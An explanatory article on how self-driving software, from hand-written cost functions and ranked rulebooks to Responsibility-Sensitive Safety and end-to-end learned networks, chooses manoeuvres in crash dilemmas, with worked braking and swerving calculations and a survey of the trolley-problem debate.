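# How Learned Driving Policies Choose in Dilemmas, and How Far Their Choices Can Be Specified and Predicted

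## Driving software and the dilemmas it can meet

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Several companies build such software, and some run taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, reported well over 100 million driverless miles in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, an account of its technology from late 2025. The earliest systems chose their manoeuvres by rules and formulas that engineers wrote. Many current ones leave much of the choice to neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples.

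The difference between written rules and a trained network hardly shows in most driving, but it becomes a problem when every manoeuvre open to the car hurts someone or breaks a rule. An engineer can, at least in principle, look up what a written rule prescribes in such a case, but a trained network contains no line of text to look up. Since the mid-2010s, people have commonly called the extreme cases the trolley problem, after a family of thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. The practical questions are how far anyone can specify a car's choice in advance and how far anyone can predict it.

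### From sensor readings to a trajectory

Driving software receives raw readings many times a second from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects). It uses them to plan a trajectory, which specifies where the car should be at each moment, usually for the next few seconds. The car follows the trajectory through commands to its steering, throttle and brakes.

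Classical driving software turns sensor readings into a trajectory through a chain of separate programs, which Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*. Perception software identifies the objects in the scene, and localisation software places the car on a stored map. A prediction program then estimates where the other road users will go. A behaviour planner selects a response, such as yielding, following or overtaking, and a motion planner turns it into an exact trajectory. Finally, control software calculates the steering angle and brake force needed to follow that trajectory.

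The choice of manoeuvre happens in the middle of this chain, and engineers can build this step in two ways. One is a hand-written planner, software that picks a manoeuvre by rules or by a cost function, a formula that scores candidate trajectories so that the planner can choose the one with the lowest score. The other is a learned policy. A policy is the function that maps what a vehicle senses to what it does next, so every self-driving car has one; a learned policy gets its behaviour from training a neural network. A car with a neural network may still use a hand-written planner, since many systems have used networks to recognise pedestrians and then passed the result to a planner made of ordinary code.

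Hawke and his colleagues at Wayve, a London company that builds learned driving policies, argue for such policies. They regard perception and control as largely mature and see prediction and behaviour planning as the bottleneck. They consider a hand-written behaviour planner an expert system, a program that tries to capture human know-how as explicit rules, and such programs are notoriously brittle. One of their examples is a pedestrian walking a bicycle. A list of categories that has only "pedestrian" and "cyclist" may not fit this person well, and the poor fit affects every later program in the chain. They propose keeping conventional control software for following the trajectory and replacing most of what comes before it with a network. Their argument is about coping with variety. They put ethics outside the paper's scope and do not address what such a network does when all the options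 are bad.

### What "end-to-end" means

Companies often describe learned driving as "end-to-end", a term that causes confusion. End-to-end training uses the error in the final driving output to adjust every part of the network, back to the sensor inputs. In the simplest case, the network proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene, and the training program measures how far it departs from the one the recorded driver took. The program then calculates which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would shrink the gap, and makes all those changes together. The part that reads the camera images therefore learns to keep whatever helps the driving. A perception network trained separately learns to label objects correctly, but gets no signal about whether its labels led to good driving.

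This procedure does not require the network to be a single block. *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a December 2025 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, compares what three companies have said about their software and shows how differently they build systems under the same label.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said at a conference in October 2025 that the company had once worked on an explicit, modular system because it was easier to debug. Tesla has since replaced that code with an end-to-end network, partly, he said, because human values were so hard to write down. Wayve trains a single foundation model, a large general-purpose network, for the entire driving task. The model uses the transformer design, as large language models do. Both companies say the advantage of one big network is its simplicity, on the theory that simple designs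 improve most as data and computing power grow.

Waymo's network has three large parts. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar readings and outputs a list of objects with learned numerical descriptions of them. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, runs alongside it. Waymo trained this model with the help of Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, where the right move is to turn around or take another route even though the lane may be physically clear. Both parts feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. A separate layer then checks those trajectories. During training, error signals pass back from the decoder through the other two parts, so the system counts as end-to-end in the sense above. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov likewise said that the phrase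 names a training strategy, not an architecture, and that "there is no consensus yet" on whether one component is best.

Developers keep parts separate for practical reasons. A language model that reasons word by word can be slow, and its response time varies. Such models also misjudge exact positions and sometimes report objects that are not there. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single-block design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Dolgov and his competitors all have products to defend, and the article suggests that both camps may exaggerate the contrast. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the company has published little about it.

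In dilemmas, the architecture matters mainly because it determines what engineers can check. If they know which objects are in a scene, they can use Waymo's object list to see whether the car detected a pedestrian. They cannot check in the same way why the decoder chose one trajectory over another, because that choice depends on trained parameters, as it does at Tesla and Wayve.

### Forced harm and norm conflict

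"Dilemma" can refer to two kinds of situation, one much more common than the other. In a forced-harm dilemma, every available manoeuvre is likely to injure someone. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* reproduces a typical example from a lecture by the philosopher Fiona Woollard. A car carrying a mother and child is travelling at the 40 mph speed limit when three drunken pedestrians stumble into the road, and the only way to miss them is to swerve into a wall.

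A norm conflict is a situation in which every available manoeuvre breaks some rule or imposes some risk, usually without certain injury. For example, a van has stopped to unload and is blocking the lane, and the road has a solid centre line. The car behind can wait indefinitely and obstruct traffic, or it can cross the line and drive on the wrong side for a few seconds. A similar conflict arises when an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light. A city driver meets norm conflicts every day but may never meet a forced-harm dilemma.

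### A worked example

In a simple example of this choice, a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry two-lane street when a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead. The car's system takes 0.2 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to act. It can then brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on dry asphalt.

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 m every second, so it uses up 2.8 m during the delay and has 9.2 m left. The speed v after braking at rate a over a distance d from an initial speed v₀ follows from v² = v₀² − 2ad. Here that gives

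v² = 13.9² − 2 × 8 × 9.2 ≈ 45, so v ≈ 6.7 m/s, or about 24 km/h.

The car hits the pedestrian at that speed, roughly 1.1 seconds after the pedestrian appeared. It needed 14.8 m to stop, less than 3 m more than it had. Braking still removes about three quarters of the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the impact speed rises to about 36 km/h.

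The alternative is to swerve into the oncoming lane. If the car steers without braking, it reaches the pedestrian 0.66 seconds after the delay ends. A sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² moves it ½ × 6 × 0.66² ≈ 1.3 m by then. That is just enough for a car 1.8 m wide to miss a pedestrian in the middle of its path, assuming the sideways force builds up at once. The car then enters the other lane at close to 50 km/h, or somewhat slower if it also brakes, since the tyres have limited grip to share between turning and braking. A motorcyclist may be coming the other way, and if both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, they approach each other at 100 km/h.

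This is a forced-harm dilemma if a motorcyclist is close by in the other lane, because both manoeuvres are then likely to injure someone. If the lane is empty, swerving breaks a traffic rule but harms no one. Often a parked van or a bend hides part of the lane, so the car can only estimate the probability that someone is there.

### Specifying a choice and predicting it

A specification states what the vehicle should do, precisely enough that its behaviour can be checked. "Drive safely" is too vague, because two honest inspectors could watch the same emergency and disagree about whether the car complied. "Brake at full force within the lane unless the sensors show the oncoming lane clear for 60 m" is precise enough. So is a maximum rate of injuries per million kilometres for a whole fleet, although it does not determine which manoeuvre the car should make in front of the pedestrian. An exact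 specification can still be foolish, and the trained network may depart from a sensible one.

Predictability is how well someone can say beforehand what the vehicle will do. People use the word for three abilities, and a person may have one of them without the others. One person may be able to predict the choice in a single case, for example that this car, with this pedestrian at 12 m and this half-hidden lane, will brake. Another may be able to give only a frequency, for example that cars with this software brake in the lane in 95 of every 100 emergencies of this kind. An engineer may be able to explain why the car chooses as it does by identifying the feature of the scene or the term in the formula that determines the choice.

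An insurer can work with frequencies alone, as life insurers do without knowing which of their customers will die this year. The motorcyclist's family, or a court, will want an explanation, and may get one after the crash even if nobody could have predicted the choice. Predicting a single case is hard, although a computer running a fixed network is in principle repeatable. Engineers who have the exact sensor readings can run the network on them again and see what it chooses. Before the event they have only a description in words, and two scenes that fit it may differ enough in light, distance or the angle of a parked van to change the result. An observer who knows that the choice depends on the visible length of the oncoming lane can work out new cases, whereas a frequency covers only cases that resemble the ones already counted.

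### Whether such dilemmas matter

Many of the people who build these cars regard emergencies like this one as a distraction. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016) reports that Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's project, said the team had never had to choose between two victims in all its journeys. He added that such a case would usually mean the car had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. The worked example supports this point, because at 44 km/h instead of 50, with the same delay and brakes, the car stops just short of the pedestrian.

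The engineer Karl Iagnemma argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) that a machine's quick reactions let it avoid the collision altogether. He was responding to a related worry, that those reactions might give the machine choices a human driver never gets. Both effects are visible when a pedestrian is 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A human who needs a full second to react covers 13.9 m in that time and hits the pedestrian at full speed, without having made a choice. The machine slows to 24 km/h before impact, and it also has time to swerve.

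David Twohig, a specialist who has worked for Waymo, made the strongest version of this claim in August 2026. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reports his view that the trolley problem is a myth, since a self-driving car should in theory never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. This can be read as a serious proposal for a design rule, that the car should never drive too fast to stop for anything that might appear. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) makes a related political argument, asking why anyone would debate whose death is acceptable instead of working for a future without road deaths.

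Davnall (2019) argues that even if the emergency arises, the car has no dilemma to solve. In his view, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, whatever the outcome turns out to be, because of how tyres grip and how little the car can know about its surroundings. Chatham similarly said that the car should almost always slam on the brakes, because its sensors are most reliable for what lies directly ahead and its control is most precise in a straight stop. Nyholm's (2023) survey of the philosophical dispute, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, includes Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice.

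The most thorough version of the objection comes from the political scientist Heather Roff. In the trolley case one person makes one decision and knows what each option will bring about. A car, as Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, points out, makes a stream of decisions in a changing scene that it sees only in part. She models this as a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state s that the car cannot observe directly. The car holds a belief b, a probability for each possible state, and revises it with every new sensor reading. A policy maps beliefs to actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total of rewards, where later rewards count for somewhat less:

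E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with γ between 0 and 1.

In the street example, the software's belief that a motorcyclist is behind the parked van might rise from 20 to 60 per cent in a tenth of a second, as a headlight comes into view. There is no single moment when the software has all the facts and makes its choice.

Roff also argues that a system that learns by maximising a reward needs very many practice episodes, and that someone must first decide which outcome counts as right in each one. Philosophers have not agreed on that, and mathematics cannot settle it. She adds that statistics on many cases support general statements about behaviour but do not show what one car will do in one case, and that the trolley case is exceptional by design. She therefore allows that frequencies can be predicted but doubts that anyone can predict the choice in a single emergency. She worries that attention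 to such freak cases crowds out better questions about who gains and who loses as these cars spread, such as whether delivery by self-driving car will reach poor districts without shops.

When she wrote her essay in 2018, she expected that cars would most likely use POMDPs. The systems described in late 2025 are large networks that turn sensor data into trajectories, and they need not calculate a belief or an expected reward explicitly. Her argument still holds, because the uncertainty comes from conditions on the street, whatever software the car uses.

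Defenders of the examples accept most of these objections but deny that they remove the choice. Geoff Keeling, whose reply Nyholm sets out, compares the trolley case to the ideal gas law. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but physicists still learn from it which quantities matter. On this view, the example can show what people's priorities are, so it does not matter that such cases are rare. *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a blunter answer. Manufacturers reply to the trolley question that they program cars to be safe, for instance with rules about keeping distance, but a car with no rule for an unavoidable collision will still do something when one comes. The same applies to Roff's point about missing training examples. Without an agreed right answer, a network has no correct behaviour to learn, but it will still act in some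 way.

The trade-off remains when the outcome of swerving is uncertain. Let p be the probability that the swerve ends in a collision with the motorcyclist, H the harm of that collision, and h the harm of hitting the pedestrian at 24 km/h. Swerving has the lower expected harm when p × H is less than h. If the head-on collision is five times as harmful as hitting the pedestrian, the break-even probability is 20 per cent. People may reject this calculation, and some would forbid the car to endanger a rider who has done nothing wrong for the sake of a pedestrian who stepped out carelessly. Nyholm notes that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both think such differences in responsibility should count in real crashes, although the classic trolley cases leave them out. Whoever adopts either approach is deciding how much risk the car should move from one person to another.

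This also limits the advice to brake. Davnall's conclusion depends on the car having little information, but a car whose lidar shows an empty oncoming lane for 80 m has quite a lot. If it still brakes in a straight line, it hits a pedestrian it could have missed. An exception for clear lanes needs a threshold, and setting one requires a judgement about acceptable risk. Even without the exception, "always brake in the lane" is a specification, perhaps a good one, and developers would still have to get a learned policy to follow it. Himmelreich's point about speed is also weaker, because the car does not have to deliberate in the last second if its designers and its training fixed the response long before. Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, gives this time to plan as a reason to hold programmers more responsible than a startled driver.

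The strongest reply concerns ordinary driving. Taken literally, Twohig's rule means that a car must never hit anyone. With the delay and brakes of the example, a car needs 6 m to stop from 30 km/h and 3 m from 20 km/h. A child can step out from between parked cars 3 m ahead, so the car would have to drive at 20 km/h or less on every residential street. A company that lets its cars drive at 30 km/h makes a trade between people, accepting a small risk to pedestrians to save time for its passengers and the traffic behind. That trade may well be reasonable.

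Passing a cyclist has the same structure. On a narrow two-lane road, every extra 10 cm of room for the cyclist brings the car 10 cm closer to oncoming traffic. Nobody would call one such pass a dilemma. But if a car passes a cyclist once every ten miles, a fleet that covers 100 million miles makes this trade ten million times, and a slight change in the cars' usual position could shift injuries from one group of road users to another. Roff is closer to her opponents on this point than her title suggests. She objects to picturing the problem as a single tragic decision, but she also writes that people trade off values all the time, and that the engineers of a system with several objectives must decide how to rank them when they conflict.

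The objectors are right to criticise the simplified dilemma, with its certain outcomes and labelled victims, and right that a dollar spent on earlier braking will probably save more lives than a dollar spent on choosing between victims. But cars distribute risk on every street, so the rarity of forced-harm dilemmas is a poor reason to ignore how they do it. The rare emergencies are especially difficult for a learned policy. They belong to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that each occur very rarely, so a network will have seen few examples of any one of them. Its response to a pedestrian at 12 m and a half-hidden lane will depend largely on what it learned from passing cyclists and slowing down beside parked cars.

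## How a hand-written planner chooses

A hand-written planner generates a set of candidate trajectories, scores each one with a cost function, and passes the lowest-scoring one to the controls. It repeats this a fraction of a second later from the car's new position. Engineers write the cost function, so in a dilemma the car's choice comes from a formula that people can read.

A doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich contains a compact example. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, scored the candidates in his simulations by

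J_total = w_LC J_LC + w_V J_V + w_Risk J_Risk

J_LC grows with the car's sideways distance from its planned route, J_V with the gap between its speed and a target speed, and J_Risk with the danger to people. The weights w set how much each cost counts relative to the others. If an engineer doubles w_V, the planner will give up only half as much speed to avoid the same danger. Geisslinger found suitable values by trial and kept them fixed, since optimising such weights systematically takes a lot of data and computing power.

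### The flip point

Suppose a planner using such a formula is driving at 50 km/h when the pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead. It can either brake in its lane or swerve into the half-hidden oncoming lane, and it scores harm from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the worst injury). The numbers are illustrative. If it brakes, it is certain to hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h, with a harm of 0.1. If it swerves, it may hit an oncoming motorcyclist, with a harm of 0.8. The probability of that collision is p, so the expected harm of swerving is 0.8 × p.

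The planner swerves when 0.8 × p is less than 0.1, so when p is below 0.125. If the engineers also add a penalty of 0.05 for entering the oncoming lane, the total for swerving becomes 0.8 × p + 0.05, and the planner swerves only when p is below 0.0625. In general, it swerves when p is below (h − c) / H, where h is the harm of braking, H is the harm of the head-on collision and c is the penalty for entering the lane.

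| p | Cost of braking | Cost of swerving, no lane charge | Cost of swerving, lane charge 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.100 | 0.032 (car swerves) | 0.082 (car swerves) |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.080 (car swerves) | 0.130 (car brakes) |
| 0.15 | 0.100 | 0.120 (car brakes) | 0.170 (car brakes) |

Anyone who knows the formula and the value of p can predict the car's choice and explain it. Testers can feed the planner artificial scenes and confirm that, with the lane charge, it swerves when p is 0.06 and brakes when p is 0.07. A regulator who finds the car too willing to endanger riders can ask for a lane charge of 0.08, which moves the flip point to 0.025, or of 0.1, at which the car never swerves. The engineers then change one number, and every car that receives the update follows the new rule.

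A weakness of weighted sums is that any penalty can outweigh any other, depending on the numbers. If the penalty is 0.05 for crossing the lane line and 0.04 for a minor injury to a pedestrian, the planner would injure the pedestrian rather than cross into an empty lane. Few people would defend that choice, and an engineer who set the lane penalty with ordinary traffic in mind might never notice the problem.

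### Strict priorities

Engineers can prevent such trades by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues set out a formal way to do this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), and used it on the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company within the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone on the road, and returns a number for how badly that outcome violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with a statement of which rules outrank which. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. If the ranking puts all the rules in a single order, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie.

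The rules measure degrees of violation because the car will sometimes have to break them. A speed-limit rule that returned only yes or no would score brief and prolonged speeding the same, so Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car stays above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking hard scores better even when the car cannot stop in time. Their system has no separate category for impossible situations, and the planner picks the least bad outcome even if all of them are catastrophic.

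One of their experiments comes close to the street example. They made the planner of a research car, a Renault Zoe travelling at 9.5 m/s, register two vehicles that appeared about 12 m ahead and moved towards it at 1 m/s. One was in the car's own lane, driving against the traffic, and the other was in the opposite lane. The team limited braking to 3.5 m/s² to make a collision certain. With a single collision rule that scored the speed at impact, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. The team then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by someone else. The planner now kept the car in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

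In the pedestrian case, lane-keeping would normally rank below collisions in a rulebook. If the collision rule scored expected harm, the flip point would return to 0.125, and the car would never injure anyone just to stay on its own side of an empty road. If the engineers ranked at-fault collisions highest, the car would brake at any p above zero, because even a tiny chance of hitting the motorcyclist would outweigh a certain injury to the pedestrian who caused the emergency.

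Milder conflicts are harder to rank. A car passing a stopped vehicle can cross the lane line to leave a wide gap, or stay in its lane and pass close by. Censi and colleagues tried ranking each priority above the other, and the car's path changed accordingly. A rulebook can leave such a pair unranked. This lets a regulator set only the priorities that matter to the public, but the manufacturer must set the rest before the planner can run. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a variant by Xiao and colleagues that sorts all rules into ranked classes, which leaves no gaps in the ranking. Even a complete ranking may not suit every road. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, offers its rankings only as reference baselines because different driving contexts call for different priorities.

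A strict order also has trouble with small probabilities. On a real street the chance of a collision is hardly ever exactly zero, so a planner that always minimised it first would seldom get as far as the rules on lanes, comfort or progress. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, who also worked on the original rulebooks, gives each rule a way of measuring risk and a threshold, and counts only the excess:

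violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Every trajectory at or below the threshold is equally acceptable under that rule, and the next rule decides between them.

Wongpiromsarn's example has a car at 15 m/s approaching people on the pavement 25 m ahead. The car can keep its speed, slow gently, brake to a stop, or keep its speed and move 1 m out of its lane. Some pedestrians take a slowing car as an invitation to cross, so the chance that someone steps out rises from 0.1 per cent if the car keeps its speed to 1 per cent if it slows gently and 2 per cent if it brakes to a stop. When the collision rule scores the square of the impact speed, slowing gently has an expected violation of 1.75, compared with 0.225 for carrying on.

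If the designer tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, the car carries on. If the designer is stricter, the car stops, or moves over if the lane rule tolerates a deviation of 1 m. If the designer considers only the worst case, and accepts an impact at the reduced speed but not at full speed, the car may slow gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for every risk measure and threshold. The example was prompted by a crash in Romania, in which a Tesla steered around someone who had fallen in front of it, crossed to the wrong side and struck an oncoming car.

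The weighted sum and the strict order are two extremes of one scheme. Wongpiromsarn (2026) points out in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that a designer who gives all rules equal rank gets the weighted sum, and one who ranks every rule above or below every other gets the strict order. Most usable planners will probably lie between these extremes.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can also write rules for avoiding crashes without scoring the harm a crash would cause. At Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed such a model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS expresses one interpretation of the legal duty of care in mathematical terms. Under its five rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or seize the right of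 way. It must also be careful where visibility is poor and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) ]₊

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the strongest acceleration that the rear car might apply during its response time.
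- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply after that.
- b_max is the strongest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.
- The brackets with a plus sign turn a negative result into zero.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, including the distance it travels before braking, and the last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. For two cars at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the formula gives 6.9 + 0.25 + 22.2 − 12.1, or about 17 m.

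If the gap shrinks below d_min, the rear car must start braking within its response time, at b_min or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) rebuilds the model in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and proves that no collisions occur in the direction of travel. Its method of turning the model into computer code preserves the proof.

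No amount of test driving gives a guarantee of this kind, but the guarantee depends on the assumed values. If a lead car can really brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap in the example is nearly 20 m, and a car that keeps 17 m may crash. Without a limit on b_max, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as already standing still. The gap would grow to 29 m, and traffic would flow badly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

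In the pedestrian emergency, RSS allows the car to swerve only if it still meets its duties to other road users. Two vehicles approaching each other at 50 km/h need about 59 m between them, if both have the response time, acceleration and b_min of the example. If an oncoming motorcyclist is closer than that, swerving would create a second dangerous situation, so the car has to brake in its lane. The fifth rule favours swerving if the oncoming lane is clear for more than that distance.

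RSS does not rank victims in an unavoidable crash. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the mechanical engineer Chris Gerdes explained an approach to such crashes that he worked on with Ford. Under this approach, the car owes a duty of care even to a person who breaks the rules, so it does everything physically possible to avoid that person, but it may not draw anyone else into the conflict. In the street example, the car would brake and spare the motorcyclist, as it would under a rulebook that puts avoiding at-fault collisions first.

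Gerdes also rejects the harm calculation behind the flip point. He thinks nobody can know in an instant how other people will react or what injuries an impact will cause. His rule avoids comparing injuries, but someone still has to decide how likely a hidden motorcyclist must be before a swerve counts as drawing one in.

### A planner that spreads risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp kept the harm calculation and added principles of fairness to it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023). For every candidate trajectory, their planner calculates a separate risk for each road user, R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would cause.

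The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, as a bell-shaped spread around the most likely path. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 6.7 m/s, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 6.4 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s. An S-shaped curve then converts the change into harm between 0 and 1:

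H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of a serious injury. The team fitted the coefficients c₀, c₁ and c_area to American crash records, with one fit for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The formula leaves out age and gender, as ethics committees and the law in many countries demand.

The planner sorts the candidates before it compares their costs. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is available only when no better kind exists. In normal driving the cost function adds up risk, comfort and progress, but once no valid trajectory is left, comfort and progress drop out and only risk counts. The risk part is itself a weighted sum:

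J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk of all road users. The team calls the aim of keeping it low the Bayes principle.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it favours equal treatment.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however improbable, raised to a power k of at least 1. This is the maximin principle, which the team takes from the philosopher John Rawls.
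- J_R is a discount on the risks of people who bear responsibility for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. The discount never reaches 100 per cent, so the car always gives their safety some weight.

These principles can disagree about the pedestrian and the motorcyclist. If the car's occupants are left out, the average risk under the Bayes principle is 0.05 for braking and 0.4 × p for swerving, so the choice again switches from swerving to braking when p rises above 0.125. The equality term gives the same threshold. A 20 per cent discount on the pedestrian's risk would lower the threshold under the Bayes principle to 0.1. The maximin term compares a harm of 0.8 to the motorcyclist with a harm of 0.1 to the pedestrian, so it favours braking whenever a collision with the motorcyclist is possible.

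With equal weights, no discount and k = 1, the terms add up to 0.25 for braking and at least 0.8 for swerving, so the car brakes however small p is. The exponent k is easy to overlook in the formula, but raising it to 10 shrinks the maximin term enough that the car swerves when p is below about 0.036.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some from recorded traffic and others built by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk. Both the ethical and the selfish planner lowered risk for everybody compared with the standard one. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower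 under the ethical planner. The team left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

The paper leaves the final weights to a social consensus. For his thesis, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey with 247 usable responses. The mean weights were 0.53 for the Bayes principle, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. However, individual answers varied widely, and most respondents were men in their twenties, largely from Germany. With these weights, the total harm to the car's own side over the 2,000 scenarios was 0.51 higher than under the selfish planner, and the harm to everyone else was 0.84 lower.

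The harm moved in the intended direction, but the net gain of 0.33 is small compared with the ethical planner's total of 15.21, and the simulation produced few accidents from which to estimate it. A version that minimised only average risk had a slightly lower total of 14.90, so the two fairness terms slightly increased harm in this test.

### Why forecasts still fail

A planner's formula can be easy to read and still produce unexpected choices, because predicting a choice also requires knowing the formula's inputs. In the street example, the planner receives only an estimate of the probability that a motorcyclist is behind the van. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, that estimate comes from a neural network. The team modelled uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not errors in detecting and locating them.

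Some of these errors affect certain people more than others. In *Enter Technico*, a commentary on the ethics of self-driving cars from an engineer's point of view, Hölzer (2025) notes that sensors have more trouble with small objects, and so with children, and that perception networks may do worse on groups that are rare in their training data. Even if the cost function has no term for age, the car may respond later to a child than to an adult in the same place. Current systems also cannot always count the people in a scene.

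Small errors in the planner's estimate of p matter most near the flip point. Suppose that, without a lane charge, the estimate is normally distributed around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.025. The flip point of 0.125 is one standard deviation away, so the car swerves in about 84 of 100 such emergencies and brakes in the other 16. An observer can predict only that frequency, not the choice in a particular emergency. If the estimate varies around 0.02 instead, the car swerves practically every time. The planner also recalculates the costs as the scene changes, so a headlight that comes into view can push the estimate past the flip point after the car has begun to swerve, when there is less road left for braking.

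A planner can also miss the best trajectory because it only chooses among the candidates it has generated. A mild swerve combined with hard braking, for example, might be best but never get a score. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm for rulebooks can stop after any amount of computing and bound how far its answer falls short of the best one. If the difference between two manoeuvres is smaller than that bound, the algorithm could return either.

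Larger rulebooks have more interactions between rules. At nuTonomy, Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules for driving in a limited area. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They also showed that engineers can safely add a new rule at the bottom of the ranking, but adding one higher up may overturn comparisons that the old rulebook had settled. An engineer can still change a priority in one line, but may need thousands of simulated scenes to find out what else the change affects.

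The rules don't cover some situations. For example, one of the 200 rules would forbid scaring farm animals, and a car without that rule will pass a herd of cows at a speed and distance determined by its other rules. Even a rule that covers the situation may be too coarse. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that their responsibility term cannot distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the street carelessly from one who is running for his life.

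Hölzer, like Davnall, favours braking, and argues that regulators should make it the default in crash scenarios. A car that always brakes in its lane doesn't need to estimate p, which removes the flip point and most of the uncertainty about its choice. It would still harm some pedestrians whom a swerve would have spared.

### The variables nobody lists

The main argument for giving up hand-written planners is that no one can list everything that matters on a road. Tesla made a version of this argument when it said that human values were too hard to write down. A driver might notice a ball rolling out from behind the van, or a headlight reflected in a shop window, and either could change the right response to the pedestrian. A cost function uses such clues only if an engineer thought to include them.

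Although they helped to create RSS, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) accept part of this argument in *Autonomous decisions*. An engineered system first reduces the scene to a list of road users, lanes and obstacles with their measurements. That list may omit too much to reflect reality, and the planner cannot recover the missing information. Statisticians call the resulting error bias. A network that maps camera images directly to driving commands avoids this source of bias but needs far more data to learn behaviour that holds up in new situations.

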